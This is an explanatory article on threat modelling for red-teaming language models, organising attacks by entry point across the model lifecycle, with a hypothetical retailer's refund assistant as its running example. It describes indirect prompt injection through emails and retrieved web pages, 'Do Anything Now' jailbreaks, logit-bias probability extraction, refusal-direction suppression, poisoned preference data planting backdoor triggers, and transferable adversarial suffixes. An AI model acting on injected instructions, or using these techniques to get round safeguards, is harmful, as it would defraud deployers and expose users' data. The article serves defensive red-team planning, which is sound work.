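# Threat modelling for LLM red teaming by entry point in the model lifecycle

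## Red teaming, threat models and the life of a language model

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna et al., 2024) traces the practice to American military simulations of the 1960s, in which a red team played the adversary and a blue team defended and fixed weaknesses. Specialists in computer and airport security later adopted it. AI developers now apply it to large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions, write code or operate other software. OpenAI has used outside red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

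No red team can try everything, so it works from a threat model, which is a description of who might attack, what they want, what they know and can access, and what needs protecting. For a language model, this description has to cover many people over a long time, because strangers on the internet, paid annotators, the company that trains the model, the business that builds a service on it and the people who write to that service all supply text that shapes what the model does. An attacker could belong to any of these groups. The entry point is the place where the attacker's material first gets into the system.

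### From raw text to a working assistant

A hypothetical retailer wants an assistant to handle customers' questions about their orders. It pays for access to a large model that another company trained and runs on its own computers. It has the model fine-tuned (trained a little further) on past support tickets, then connects it to its help pages, its customer email inbox and a function that issues refunds. The company that trains the model is the developer and the retailer is the deployer. This arrangement is ordinary, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use a customer service chatbot built on another company's system as their example of deployment. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, observe that organisations more often split the work this way for generative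 AI than for older systems that only classify or forecast.

The assistant's history begins with data collection, well before the retailer is involved. The developer's staff and hired data workers gather text from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a format that a model can learn from. They choose what to keep, but what they can gather depends on the people who write web pages, most of whom have no dealings with the developer. The dataset is too large for anyone to check by reading it. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that training a model of 520 billion parameters efficiently may take 11 trillion tokens, each a word or a piece of one.

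In pretraining, the developer runs this text through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that set how strongly the model's internal units act on one another, until the model predicts text well. The few people who handle the system at this stage are the developer's engineers and sometimes the staff of a firm that rents out the chips. Between them, they can change the training code, the mixture of data and the weights.

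Pretraining produces a base model that can continue a text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, trains it on a much smaller and better set of examples, each pairing a request with the answer a good assistant would give. People write these examples, though developers increasingly generate them artificially, which saves labour. Whoever writes or selects the examples directly influences how the model responds to requests.

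Preference training comes next. In OpenAI's version for InstructGPT, which Vassilev and colleagues use as their example, annotators compared answers, and the developer used these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. For mathematics and code, a developer can reward answers that pass an automatic check. Annotators don't change the language model's weights directly, but their comparisons affect how the reward model scores large numbers of answers, so Verma and colleagues count the annotation process among the places where an attacker could plant material. Developers alternate between these training methods and testing until the model meets their specification, so in practice the steps don't follow a strict order.

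The finished model is a set of files that hold the weights and supporting parts such as the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. The developer has two main ways to distribute the model. It can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight, or it can keep them and offer access through an API, which lets other companies' software send text and receive answers. Anyone who downloads the files can alter them and pass the altered copy on. Bengio and colleagues add that open-weight models are easier to strip of their safeguards and that nobody can recall them after release. When a developer hosts the model itself, outsiders cannot access the files directly, but the developer may still let customers fine-tune through the API. The retailer uploads its tickets this way, the developer's machines train a private copy, and the retailer uses that copy without seeing the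 weights. The retailer also inherits the effects of whatever happened earlier in the model's development. It can learn little about those stages because developers of the most advanced models publish only limited information on how they build and safeguard them.

Deployment makes the model part of a larger system. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the distinction with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. The retailer's engineers write the refund policy into a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places before every conversation. They add retrieval, which looks up the help pages relevant to a question and copies them into the model's input. They also give the model tools, which are functions it can call, including the refund function. Staff who edit help pages can now add text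 to the model's input, and so can any customer who sends an email. According to Vassilev and colleagues, many weaknesses of such applications arise because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. A sentence in a customer's email can therefore act as an instruction to the model.

This is more serious when the model can call functions. Verma and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Pelrine and colleagues attacked a fictional food-delivery service built on OpenAI's GPT-4, with functions for showing the menu, placing orders and checking whether a customer was due a refund. Through typed messages alone, the researchers obtained a full description of the service's internal functions. They also got the application to pass unchecked input to a function that queried the database, which opened the database to attack. Part of the fault lay in the application, which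 accepted the model's output without checking it. Models newer than GPT-4 may resist those particular messages, but replacing the model would not fix that flaw in the application.

Updates continue for as long as the service runs. The developer may revise the hosted model, and the retailer may change the system prompt, rewrite help pages or fine-tune again on newer tickets. Both can use feedback from users, which gives them some influence over later versions. An assistant that a red team tested in March may be a different system by June, even if the retailer's engineers have changed nothing.

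The stages Bengio and colleagues describe end with monitoring and updates, but developers also retire models. When a developer switches off a hosted model, the retailer has to move its assistant to a successor that may respond differently to the old system prompt. Conversation logs, uploaded tickets and the credentials for the refund function outlast the model unless someone deletes or revokes them. A developer cannot retire an open-weight model this way, because downloaded copies keep working.

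### Red teaming and benchmark evaluation

Developers test models at many of these points, but most of that testing is not red teaming. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines a benchmark evaluation as an assessment of a model's outputs against a fixed test set, usually automated. Because the tests stay the same, developers can use them to compare models or track one model over time. A red team looks for failures that nobody has identified yet. Verma and colleagues compare evaluation to running existing tests in software engineering, and red teaming to discovering bugs and writing new tests for them.

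The two activities also support different conclusions. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* points out that a developer can patch a model against the prompts in a public benchmark, or train on them, so a perfect score does not show that the model is secure. A low score is still evidence of weaknesses. A red team needs only one success to show that a failure is possible.

A clean benchmark result can be useful evidence, but its strength depends on how often the harm occurs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far one result can shift a reasonable belief. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one request in a hundred. The chance that 300 independent requests all pass is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent, so a clean result is good evidence that the model does not fail that often. If the model fails once in a million requests, the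 same 300 tests all pass 99.97 per cent of the time, so a clean result is almost uninformative. A benchmark needs about ten times as many tests to be equally informative about a harm ten times rarer. Kaur audited eight evaluation suites by this standard and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Those calculations assume a fixed scoring method and roughly independent trials. A real attacker adjusts each request to the last answer, rather than drawing requests at random, and keeps going until one works. Red teaming is therefore useful in practice where failures are rare but someone has a reason to look for them. A high rate of successful attacks does not necessarily make a good test. Kaur extends the argument to adaptive and automated red teaming, where a procedure's value depends on how much its results differ between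 a safe system and an unsafe one. If a careless judge scores an attack as successful against every model, the result does not help the owner tell whether their model is safe.

The boundary between red teaming and benchmarking has become less clear as red teams have automated their work. NVIDIA's researchers, who drew on interviews with practitioners, list "manual" among the defining features of red teaming. Yet Vassilev and colleagues describe automated red teaming in which one model writes attacks, a second is the target and a third judges the outcome. NVIDIA also stores exploits found by people and replays them against other models with garak, a toolkit that covers more than 120 categories of vulnerability. An exploit reused in this way is effectively a benchmark item. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that such methods blur the line with safety benchmarking and that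 people now use the term "red teaming" very broadly. The more useful criterion for red teaming is whether the testers, human or program, are searching for something new.

Red teaming is only one part of testing. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) follows the US cybersecurity agency CISA in treating it as a subset of testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The retailer would still want an ordinary benchmark to measure how often its assistant misquotes the returns policy to honest customers.

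### The four parts of a threat model

A threat model for the support assistant has four parts: the assets, the attacker's goals, the attacker's knowledge and the attacker's capabilities. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things, but have no separate heading for assets. Assets are still worth listing first because they differ between deployers, even when the model is the same. The retailer has to protect its customers' names, addresses and order histories, the money behind the refund function, the system prompt, the fine-tuned copy of the model, and the operation of the service. A publisher using the same hosted model to summarise news would probably have no refunds to protect and would put the accuracy of the summaries near the top of its list.

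For goals, Verma and colleagues adapt a scheme of four from earlier work on machine learning security.

- Confidentiality concerns the owner's secrets, such as weights and prompts. A competitor might chat with the assistant until it discloses its system prompt, and with it the retailer's rules for granting refunds.
- Privacy concerns sensitive data about users, along with other confidential material in the training data. An attacker might get the assistant to repeat a customer's home address that it picked up from the old tickets.
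- Integrity concerns whether the system behaves as its owner intends. A customer might word an email so that the assistant pays a refund that the retailer does not owe.
- Availability concerns whether the service works for those who need it. An attacker might flood the assistant with long requests until the retailer exhausts its quota with the developer and real customers get no answer.

Other authors classify attackers' goals differently. Vassilev and colleagues fold confidentiality into privacy and add a separate goal of misuse, where the attacker tries to get round restrictions on what the model will produce. Attackers usually do this with a jailbreak, a user input that gets a model to break its safety rules. Verma and colleagues count jailbreaks as attacks on integrity, which keeps the list at four but groups cheating a retailer with seeking forbidden instructions. Neither scheme covers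 harm that occurs without an attacker, such as when an assistant invents a delivery date for an honest customer, because such harm falls outside a threat model.

Security researchers use the terms black-box and white-box to describe degrees of knowledge and access. A person with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, while a person with white-box access can also examine the weights and internal workings. The assistant's customers have black-box access. The developer's engineers have white-box access, as does anyone who downloads an open-weight model. Vassilev and colleagues define the terms by how much the attacker knows, and place grey-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its weights. They regard black-box attacks as the most practical. White-box attacks rest on strong assumptions, but are worth studying because they test a system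 against the worst case.

Black-box access varies in how much information and control it gives an attacker. Some APIs return the probabilities that the model assigned to possible next tokens and let the caller adjust how it generates text, while a chat window shows only the finished answer. An attacker with black-box access can also develop attacks on an open-weight model, whose internals are visible, and Vassilev and colleagues report that some of these attacks also succeed against closed models. The retailer's own red team can read the system prompt, the help pages and the refund code, but it reaches the model only through the developer's API.

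Capabilities are what the attacker can do to the system, as distinct from what he knows about it. Vassilev and colleagues name four for generative AI: control over some of the training data, control over the model's weights, control over resources that the system reads while in use, and the ability to send it queries. A customer who types into the retailer's chat window can only send queries, while one who sends an email controls a resource that the assistant will read. If the retailer later fine-tunes the model on that email, the customer also controls a small part of the training data.

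## What counts as an entry point

An entry point is the place in the model lifecycle where something the attacker controls first gets into the system. For example, a customer might email a retailer to say that its support assistant must refund an order the customer never placed. If the assistant reads the email, calls the refund function and sends the money, the entry point is the retailer's email inbox. In other attacks, the attacker might control a web page that a developer collects for pretraining, an annotator's comparison of two answers or a file of altered weights.

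The term comes from software security. OWASP's *CRV2 AppThreatModeling*, a guide for web application developers and reviewers, defines entry points as the interfaces through which potential attackers can interact with an application or supply it with data. *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Enterprise Software* (Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing) uses a stricter definition so that a program can find the entry points in SAP's business software. It counts a method (a piece of code that other code can call) as a direct entry point if a user or another system calls it and passes it data, if it reads stored data such as a file, or if it requests data from another system and receives a reply. A method that gets its data from a direct entry point is an indirect entry point.

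Under those rules, the code that fetches the retailer's email is a direct entry point, and the code that pastes the email into the model's input is an indirect one. For language models, it is more practical to count only the place where input first arrives. Text passes through almost every part of an assistant, so a list that included indirect entry points would contain nearly every component and not help anyone decide what to test. The later components still matter as steps on the attack path, the chain of events from the entry point to the harm.

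The entry point also depends on where the system begins. The same email enters the retailer's system through its inbox and the developer's system through the API, inside a request from a paying business. Both descriptions are correct, so a red team should state whose system it is describing.

Some attackers take data out of a system without putting anything in. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of attacks on machine learning, describes reading the training data as the simplest and arguably weakest attack on training. A thief who copies old support tickets from an unprotected server would be an example. A red team that listed only entry points would miss this theft. Manadhata and colleagues can account for it because their measure of a system's attack surface also includes exit points, the methods that send data out.

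### The refund email and five neighbouring notions

The customer used indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material that a model reads on someone else's behalf. The customer could have used the same inbox for a different technique, such as attaching a forged receipt with no instructions in it. Typing the same words into the chat window would be direct prompt injection, through a different entry point. Verma and colleagues observe that people use "prompt injection" for both the direct and indirect forms, so a deployer who hears only that term cannot know which channel to protect.

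The harm was the retailer's lost money. Another email to the same inbox might make the assistant disclose a stranger's address, which would be a different harm by the same route.

Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* describes a vulnerability as a weakness that makes a threat possible. The refund email exploited at least two: the shared channel for instructions and data, and a refund function that doesn't check whether the order exists. The inbox worked as the retailer intended, receiving messages from customers. If the retailer adds the missing check, it removes a vulnerability, but the inbox remains an entry point. Howard, Pincus and Wing relied on this difference in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* when they proposed comparing versions of a system by counting opportunities for attack instead of bugs. Manadhata and colleagues applied the idea to three successive versions of one SAP component.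 The number of entry and exit points, which is not a count of bugs, rose from 63 to 67 to 75, mostly because SAP added features.

A trust boundary is a line across which data or commands pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. Security guides often treat it as the same thing as an entry point. OWASP's guide states that entry and exit points "define a trust boundary", and Microsoft's *Security Briefs* recommends recording entry points as trust boundaries when drawing a system. The refund email shows why the two should be kept separate. The email crosses one boundary at the inbox, and the assistant's request crosses another at the refund function, which has the authority to move money. The attacker's text is already inside the system when that request is made, so the refund function is a trust boundary but not an entry point. Conversely, an engineer who tampers with the developer's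 training code uses an entry point but may cross no boundary that the developer has drawn, because the developer already trusts its engineers.

The last of the five is the type of attacker. A competitor posing as a customer or a fraudster who had taken over a customer's account could have sent the same email. Papernot and colleagues make the same point about network intrusion detectors. An insider who can examine the detector and an outsider who can only watch network traffic face the same attack surface, although the insider knows much more. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists attacker models separately from lifecycle stages for a similar reason. It adds that one person can move between attacker models, for instance by starting as an ordinary user and later publishing a web page for the model to retrieve.

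Some schemes for recording attacks have no separate category for the entry point. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's AI red team describes its findings by system, actor, techniques, weakness and impact. A tester using that scheme could record almost everything about the refund email, but would have to mention the inbox under the system or the techniques.

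### From two kinds of attack to a pipeline

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) described an early version of the lifecycle idea. Their example was an intrusion detector that learns to classify network traffic as normal or hostile. A causative attack changes what the detector learns by influencing its training data. An exploratory attack probes the detector without affecting its training, for instance to find hostile traffic it lets through. Barreno and colleagues also classified attacks by how specific they are, from one chosen exploit to any exploit that works, and by the kind of violation. An integrity attack makes the detector pass hostile traffic as normal. An availability attack causes so many errors that the detector becomes unusable and the administrator may switch it off.

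Only the division into causative and exploratory attacks concerns where the attacker gets in, and it was useful in practice because it separated the defences. Against causative attacks, Barreno and colleagues proposed regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions so that a few odd examples have less effect on what the detector learns. Against exploratory attacks, they mainly proposed hiding information from the attacker. They called this work speculative, but Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that an attacker could make the SpamBayes filter useless with access to only 1 per cent of its training messages.

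Barreno and colleagues also noticed a case that doesn't fit neatly into their division. Some detectors keep learning from live traffic, so anyone who can send traffic may be able to influence what they learn. The network connection is then an entry point for both kinds of attack.

A decade later, Papernot and colleagues extended the analysis from the learning algorithm to the whole system around it. (Verma and colleagues took their four attacker goals from the 2018 version of this work.) In Papernot and colleagues' pipeline, a system collects input from sensors or stored data, processes it into a digital form, runs a model on it and passes the output to something that acts on it. In a self-driving car, a camera image becomes pixels, the model recognises a stop sign and the car stops. An attacker can interfere at any of these steps or while training data is being collected.

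The pipeline separates attackers who can edit the model's input directly from those who can only change what the sensor records. Papernot and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kurakin and colleagues printed images they had altered to fool an object recognition model, then fed photographs of the printouts to the model, which still misclassified them. Sharif and colleagues printed similar patterns on glasses frames and got a face recognition model to misclassify the wearer. Barreno and colleagues' older division would put these attacks in the same exploratory class as editing pixels inside the computer. A defender has more reason to worry about the glasses, because wearing them requires no access to the computer.

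For attacks on training, Papernot and colleagues distinguish between attackers who can change only the labels on examples, those who can change the examples themselves, and those who can alter the learning algorithm. They also cite a theorem by Kearns and colleagues, which states that if an attacker can modify a fraction β of the training data, a learning algorithm can achieve an error rate of ε only if β is at most ε/(1 + ε). An accuracy of 90 per cent (ε = 0.1) is therefore possible only if the attacker controls no more than about 9 per cent of the data. A system can still be unsafe below that limit, as the spam filter showed.

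The refund email fits awkwardly into both schemes. It does not affect training, so it would be exploratory under Barreno and colleagues' scheme, but they defined exploratory attacks as attempts to discover information, and the customer wanted money. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* defines exploratory attacks more loosely, as exploitation of the classifier, which comes closer to describing the email. In Papernot and colleagues' pipeline, the email would count as manipulated input. But their main examples are classifiers, where a manipulated input typically produces a wrong answer about that input, such as a misread stop sign. An email to the support assistant can change what the model does with the retailer's instructions and tools.

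Vassilev and colleagues reflect this change in their index of attacks, which lists indirect prompt injection for generative AI but not for predictive AI. Language models also added entry points that fall between training and a single use. A help page or a note in an assistant's long-term memory can influence thousands of conversations without changing any weights. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang therefore make retrieval and memory a separate stage in their eight-stage lifecycle.

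### Organising a red team by entry point, harm or technique

Verma and colleagues' taxonomy organises attacks by entry point, with five levels of access. They argue that this makes clear what an attacker must be able to do and lets practitioners concentrate their defences on the most vulnerable points. The retailer could test this argument by listing the ways to obtain a false refund. A customer could type a request into the chat window or send an email. Someone with a staff login could edit a help page that the assistant retrieves. Others could plant a ticket among those the retailer uses for fine-tuning, or tamper with the model's weights at the developer. The harm is the same in each case, but the access required ranges from an email address to a place inside the developer's systems. The people who can respond also differ, since the retailer controls who edits its help pages but only the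 developer can secure the model's weights.

Grouping attacks by goal hides these differences and creates repetition. Vassilev and colleagues' index for generative AI is arranged by goal and lists prompt injection under all four: availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. A red team that divided its work this way could have four groups attacking the same chat window and nobody looking at the fine-tuning data.

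The entry point is the earliest place to put a defence, but often not the best one. A filter on the retailer's inbox would have to recognise a malicious instruction in any wording. Having the refund function check that the order exists is much simpler, and would stop a refund for a nonexistent order however the attacker got in. A red team that organises its work by entry point therefore has to follow each attack to its end before recommending a fix.

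A list of entry points also doesn't show which ones deserve attention first. To rank them, Manadhata and colleagues divided the damage an attacker could do through each method by the effort needed to gain access to it. In their worked example, a method has a damage score of 73. If anyone can call it, the effort counts as 1 and the ratio is 73. If only other parts of SAP's platform can call it, the effort counts as 18 and the ratio falls to about 4. These numbers depend on SAP's own severity ratings and the researchers' choice of scale, so they are useful for ranking methods but not for measuring risk.

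Harm categories are better suited to policy decisions, as Verma and colleagues accept. An executive deciding whether to launch the assistant, or a regulator deciding whether to restrict it, mainly wants to know whether it might disclose customers' addresses, and is less concerned with how. Harm categories can also reflect an industry's concerns. A bank, for example, might add a category for giving investment advice when the assistant should abstain. Finally, harm categories cover mistakes that nobody provoked, which a list of entry points does not include.

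Verma and colleagues say that schemes based on technique miss the nuances of different attacks and lack a threat model. That is a fair criticism of planning by technique, but it undervalues how useful these schemes are to people who build tools. In the HackAPrompt competition, Schulhoff and colleagues collected more than 600,000 adversarial prompts. Every challenge required entrants to make a model ignore its instructions and output either a set phrase or a hidden key. Entrants all used the same entry point and sought nearly the same result, so sorting the prompts by entry point or by harm would leave them in one group. The organisers sorted them by technique, such as disguising words or splitting a request into parts. Programmers can automate such techniques and reuse them against other systems.

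The entry point is the better place to start when dividing a red team's work, as long as testers also record the technique and harm for each attack they try.

### Failures with no attacker

Suppose the retailer fine-tunes its model on ordinary support tickets and then finds that the assistant refuses fewer dangerous requests. Nobody attacked the retailer, but it has a new vulnerability. The service it used to upload the tickets is an entry point because an attacker could use it, although nothing an attacker controlled went through it this time. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit or trigger by accident, and they list fine-tuning that removes safeguards as an example. In their terms, an attack has to be intentional. Vassilev (2025), in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, similarly distinguishes inherent risks, such as errors and flaws in implementation,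 from adversarial risks, which come from deliberate actions.

If a stranger later gets dangerous instructions out of the weakened assistant, the entry point is the chat window. If someone had deliberately uploaded examples to remove the safeguards, the entry point would have been the fine-tuning service, even if the resulting weights were identical. Papernot and colleagues describe poisoning as a case of learning from noisy data, which need not be adversarial, and a training algorithm cannot distinguish malicious examples from accidental ones. The retailer should therefore test the assistant's safety after every round of fine-tuning, whether or not it suspects anyone. Intent matters when the retailer estimates how likely the failure is, because an attacker can keep trying until the safeguards fail, while an accident depends on what the tickets contain.

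Personal data that enters a training set by accident is an asset rather than an entry point. Suppose an old support ticket contains a customer's home address, the model memorises it during fine-tuning, and a stranger later extracts it by asking questions in the chat. The entry point is the chat window, because the stranger supplied the questions there and did not put the address in the training data. Verma and colleagues report that Nasr and colleagues extracted large amounts of training data from ChatGPT, including personal information, by sending it queries. If an honest customer had received the address by chance, the retailer would have a privacy breach with no attack and no entry point to record.

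The retailer's most effective defence is to remove addresses from the tickets before training, well before the entry point. That would not protect addresses held elsewhere. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn that a defence against memorisation does not stop a retrieval system from showing users documents they should not see, and they recommend that any privacy test specify where the data is.

### The several meanings of "poisoning"

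Papernot and colleagues used "poisoning" to mean inserting, editing or removing examples in a training set. Researchers now also use the word for tampering with many other things. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang consider the term insufficient on its own, because the poisoned object could be pretraining data, alignment data, retrieved documents, tool descriptions, a model's memory, a benchmark or a monitoring log. In the retailer's case, four of these would differ as follows.

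| Poisoned material | Who could plant it | What it changes | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Someone whose web pages the developer collects | The weights of the base model and of models built on it | Retrain, or try to train the behaviour away |
| Preference labels | An annotator, or someone using an annotator's account | The reward model, and through it the language model's weights | Discard the labels and repeat the later training |
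| Retrieved documents | Someone who can edit the help pages | The model's input whenever it retrieves the page | Correct or delete the page and any stored copies |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever writes or maintains the tool | The model's input whenever the software loads the description | Restore the description or disconnect the tool |

Poisoned pretraining data and poisoned help pages have little in common. The retailer can remove a bad help page in minutes, but it can't repair another company's base model. A poisoned benchmark differs from both because it misleads the people who evaluate the assistant without changing the assistant itself.

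Vassilev and colleagues use narrower terms. Data poisoning requires control over training data, model poisoning requires control over the model's parameters, and altering a document that the model will read in use is indirect prompt injection. These terms are clearer, but some attacks fit none of them well. If a dishonest employee changes the returns period on a help page from 30 days to 300, the assistant will misinform customers even though the page contains no injected instructions. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang would call this poisoning of the retrieval system, which names the affected material. Without that detail, a claim that a model resists poisoning is hard to interpret, because the developer may have tested only for poisoned training data, which would leave the retailer's help pages exposed.

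## Ordering entry points by the access an attacker needs

After listing its entry points, a red team has to decide which to test first and who should test them. Verma and colleagues order entry points by the access an attacker needs. Their taxonomy starts with attacks that need only a chat window, which anyone can attempt, and ends with attacks on training, which they expect mainly from insiders and states.

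They draw this order as a row of five boxes: the application's input, the model's API, the material placed in its context, its internals and its training process. The same row also runs backwards through the lifecycle, from late entry points such as a chat window to early ones such as training data. One row can show both orders only if attackers need more access to get in earlier. They often do, but some of the easiest ways to reach a model's training data are exceptions.

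### Five levels and one addition

Attacks through application input, which is whatever an ordinary user can type, require the least access. The retailer's software inserts each customer's message into a template beside the system prompt, so the customer controls only the message. Attackers at this level write jailbreaks by hand, which takes time and ingenuity but little technical skill. Shen and colleagues studied 6,847 prompts collected from four public platforms over six months to May 2023. In one well-known family, "Do Anything Now", the user asks the model to play a character without its usual restrictions. Verma and colleagues give a hostile journalist as a typical attacker. They add that developers have patched most published prompts of this kind in their commercial models, though people can always write new ones.

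The API comes next. A programmer can use it to send requests automatically and adjust settings that a chat window hides. Likely attackers include competitors who want to copy a model. Verma and colleagues treated jailbreaks and direct attacks through the API as separate levels in the 2024 version of their paper. The 2025 journal version groups both under direct attacks but keeps a separate box for each kind of access.

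API access can let an attacker work out token probabilities that the API doesn't return, if it offers a setting called logit bias. A model gives every possible next token a score, or logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Logit bias lets a caller add a number to a chosen token's score. If the API returns only the top-scoring token, the caller can raise another token's bias until that token is returned instead. The smallest bias that achieves this equals the gap between the two original scores. If the gap is g, the lower-scoring token's probability is e^(−g) times the top token's, so a gap of 2.3 makes it about a tenth as likely. Since all the probabilities add up to 1, an attacker who knows every gap can calculate every probability. Morris and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct hidden prompts from lists of next-token probabilities.

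This method requires a separate search for every token in the vocabulary. Finlayson and colleagues found one that needs fewer requests, because the number grows with the width of the model's internal layers, which is much smaller than the vocabulary. Developers can prevent both methods by removing the setting, and most do not offer it. An attacker's access at this level therefore depends partly on which features the developer offers.

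Verma and colleagues also put embeddings at the API level, where they fit less well. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and retrieval systems store embeddings to find related passages. Researchers have reconstructed the original text from embeddings. To do this to the retailer's stored tickets, an attacker would first have to copy the embeddings from the retailer's database, and an account with the developer's API does not give access to that database.

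Infusion attacks, at the third level, use retrieved documents, worked examples or tool descriptions that the model reads in its context. In 2023, a user asked Microsoft's Bing chat for the best films of 2022 and received a fraudulent link for an Amazon gift card. One of the web pages Bing had retrieved contained instructions in white text. The likely attacker is anyone who can write to a source the model uses, in this case whoever controlled the page.

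Verma and colleagues describe infusion as requiring more access than the API. That is doubtful in the Bing case, because the page's author needed no account with the company that ran the model. Neither kind of access clearly includes the other, since an API customer can send queries and study the answers, while a web page's author can plant text but may never see what the model does with it.

At the fourth level, inference attacks, the attacker has the model's weights and can change its activations, the numbers its internal units produce while it processes an input. Wang and Shu added fixed sets of numbers, called steering vectors, to the activations to break a model's safety training. Arditi and colleagues offer an explanation of why such attacks can work. They traced refusal in 13 open chat models to a single direction in the activations, so an attacker can suppress refusals by suppressing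 that direction. The attack doesn't change the weights, so inspecting them afterwards would not reveal it.

Verma and colleagues expect attackers at this level and the next to be insiders or states. That is reasonable for a model hosted by its developer, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the same access to their own copy. They could use it to produce forbidden text, but changing its activations would not affect what the retailer's customers receive.

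Training attacks require the most access. The attacker corrupts the training data, changes the training algorithm or alters the weights. For example, Rando and Tramèr poisoned human feedback data to plant a trigger word that unlocks harmful answers. An attacker has reason to make this effort because a backdoor can give lasting control, which a single jailbreak does not.

The boundary between inference and training attacks depends on money as well as access. Verma and colleagues say that an inference attacker has the weights but cannot afford the computing power to fine-tune them. Inference attacks change only the forward pass, in which the model turns an input into an output. Training attacks also use the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights or the input to get a different result. If the price of computing fell, an inference attacker could carry out training attacks without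 gaining any more access.

Compound systems, in which several models or tools work together, fall outside this order. Verma and colleagues depict them as several interacting copies of their diagram and don't assign them a box or a typical attacker. One of their examples is a system in which models debate a question to reach a better answer. Amayuelas and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls just one persuasive participant can compromise the result.

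Such attacks would be hard to place at a single level because the attacker may have different access to each component. Suppose the retailer's assistant summarises customers' emails and sends the summaries to a supplier's ordering agent. A customer can email the retailer and has no account with the supplier, yet the customer's words may reach both models.

### Planning an attack and carrying it out

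Many attacks need one kind of access to plan and another to execute. Verma and colleagues file each attack under the highest level of access it needs in either phase.

A backdoor is the clearest example of classifying an attack by the highest level of access it needs. The attacker plants poisoned examples in the training data (level 5) and later triggers the backdoor with an ordinary message (level 1). The backdoor counts as a training attack, even though its final step looks like normal use. The rule makes sense here because someone who can only send messages could not have created the backdoor. It also gives each attack one place in the taxonomy, which avoids the repetition caused by grouping attacks by goal.

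The rule produces a stranger result for what Verma and colleagues call transparent jailbreaks. The attacker has the target model's weights and uses the backward pass to search for a message that makes the model misbehave, then types that message into the chat window. Planning is again at level 5 and execution at level 1, so this too counts as a training attack, even though the attacker changes neither the training data nor the weights. Nothing the attacker controls enters the system until the message arrives, so the entry point, as defined here, is the chat window.

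The two attacks have the same score but need different defences. Once a backdoor is in a model, finding its trigger can be difficult or impossible, so the developer has good reason to check data before training. A message found by automated search is often gibberish, so a filter that rejects improbable text can often catch it at the chat window. Some attackers avoid such filters by restricting the search to natural-sounding text, but the retailer would still face the attack at the chat window. A retailer that saw only the label "training attack" might assume it could do nothing.

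The person who finds an attack and the person who uses it may also be different. Verma and colleagues point out that someone who finds a successful message can publish it. The researcher who found it needed the model's weights and a lot of computing power, but anyone who copies it needs only the chat window. The highest level of access therefore reflects what the attack's inventor needs, and may greatly overstate what later users need.

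A red team can keep the sorting rule for its index and record both phases of each attack in its notes. It would list the backdoor as "training data, then chat window" and the transparent jailbreak as "target's weights, then chat window". Recording both phases also shows what else an attack depends on. For instance, if only the attacker knows a backdoor's trigger, the attacker must still get that trigger to the deployed model.

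### Preparing on someone else's model

Attackers often lack the target's weights, so they prepare on a proxy, an open model they can study in its place. Zou and colleagues did this in 2023 with a method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which adds meaningless tokens to the end of a harmful request, then repeatedly replaces them with others that make an open model more likely to comply. They searched for endings that worked on many requests and on several open models, including the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna. They reported that these endings also worked against ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, whose weights they did not have.

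Verma and colleagues place this method among direct attacks because the attacker has only API access to the target model. Read literally, the sorting rule would put it at level 5, because planning required full access to a model's weights. Verma and colleagues add that the same method could count as a training attack if someone ran it on the target's own weights, so in effect they sort by access to the target.

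A threat model should list the proxy model as one of the attacker's resources, like computing power, and keep it separate from the attacker's access to the system. This is more useful to a system's owner because the retailer can limit who reaches its assistant, and the developer can guard its weights, but neither can stop people from downloading a proxy such as Vicuna.

The distinction is weaker when the target is an adapted open-weight model. If the retailer had fine-tuned a public model on support tickets, an attacker could download the same model and prepare attacks on it, since it would closely resemble the assistant. The attacker would still have only black-box access to the assistant, but the retailer would be wise to test as though the attacker could see most of its weights.

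Verma and colleagues do not apply the principle consistently. They class a search method as a transferable direct attack only if its inventors have shown through extensive experiments that its results work on other models, and they class similar methods without such experiments as training attacks. This is a cautious way to summarise the literature, but it means that new experiments could move an unchanged method from the top of the order to near the bottom.

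However, Verma and colleagues cite later work suggesting that triggers found on one model may not work reliably on others, particularly models trained on human preferences. A red team that prepares attacks on a proxy model therefore has to test them on the real target. If the attacks fail there, that doesn't show that an attacker with a closer proxy would also fail.

### Attacks filed in two places

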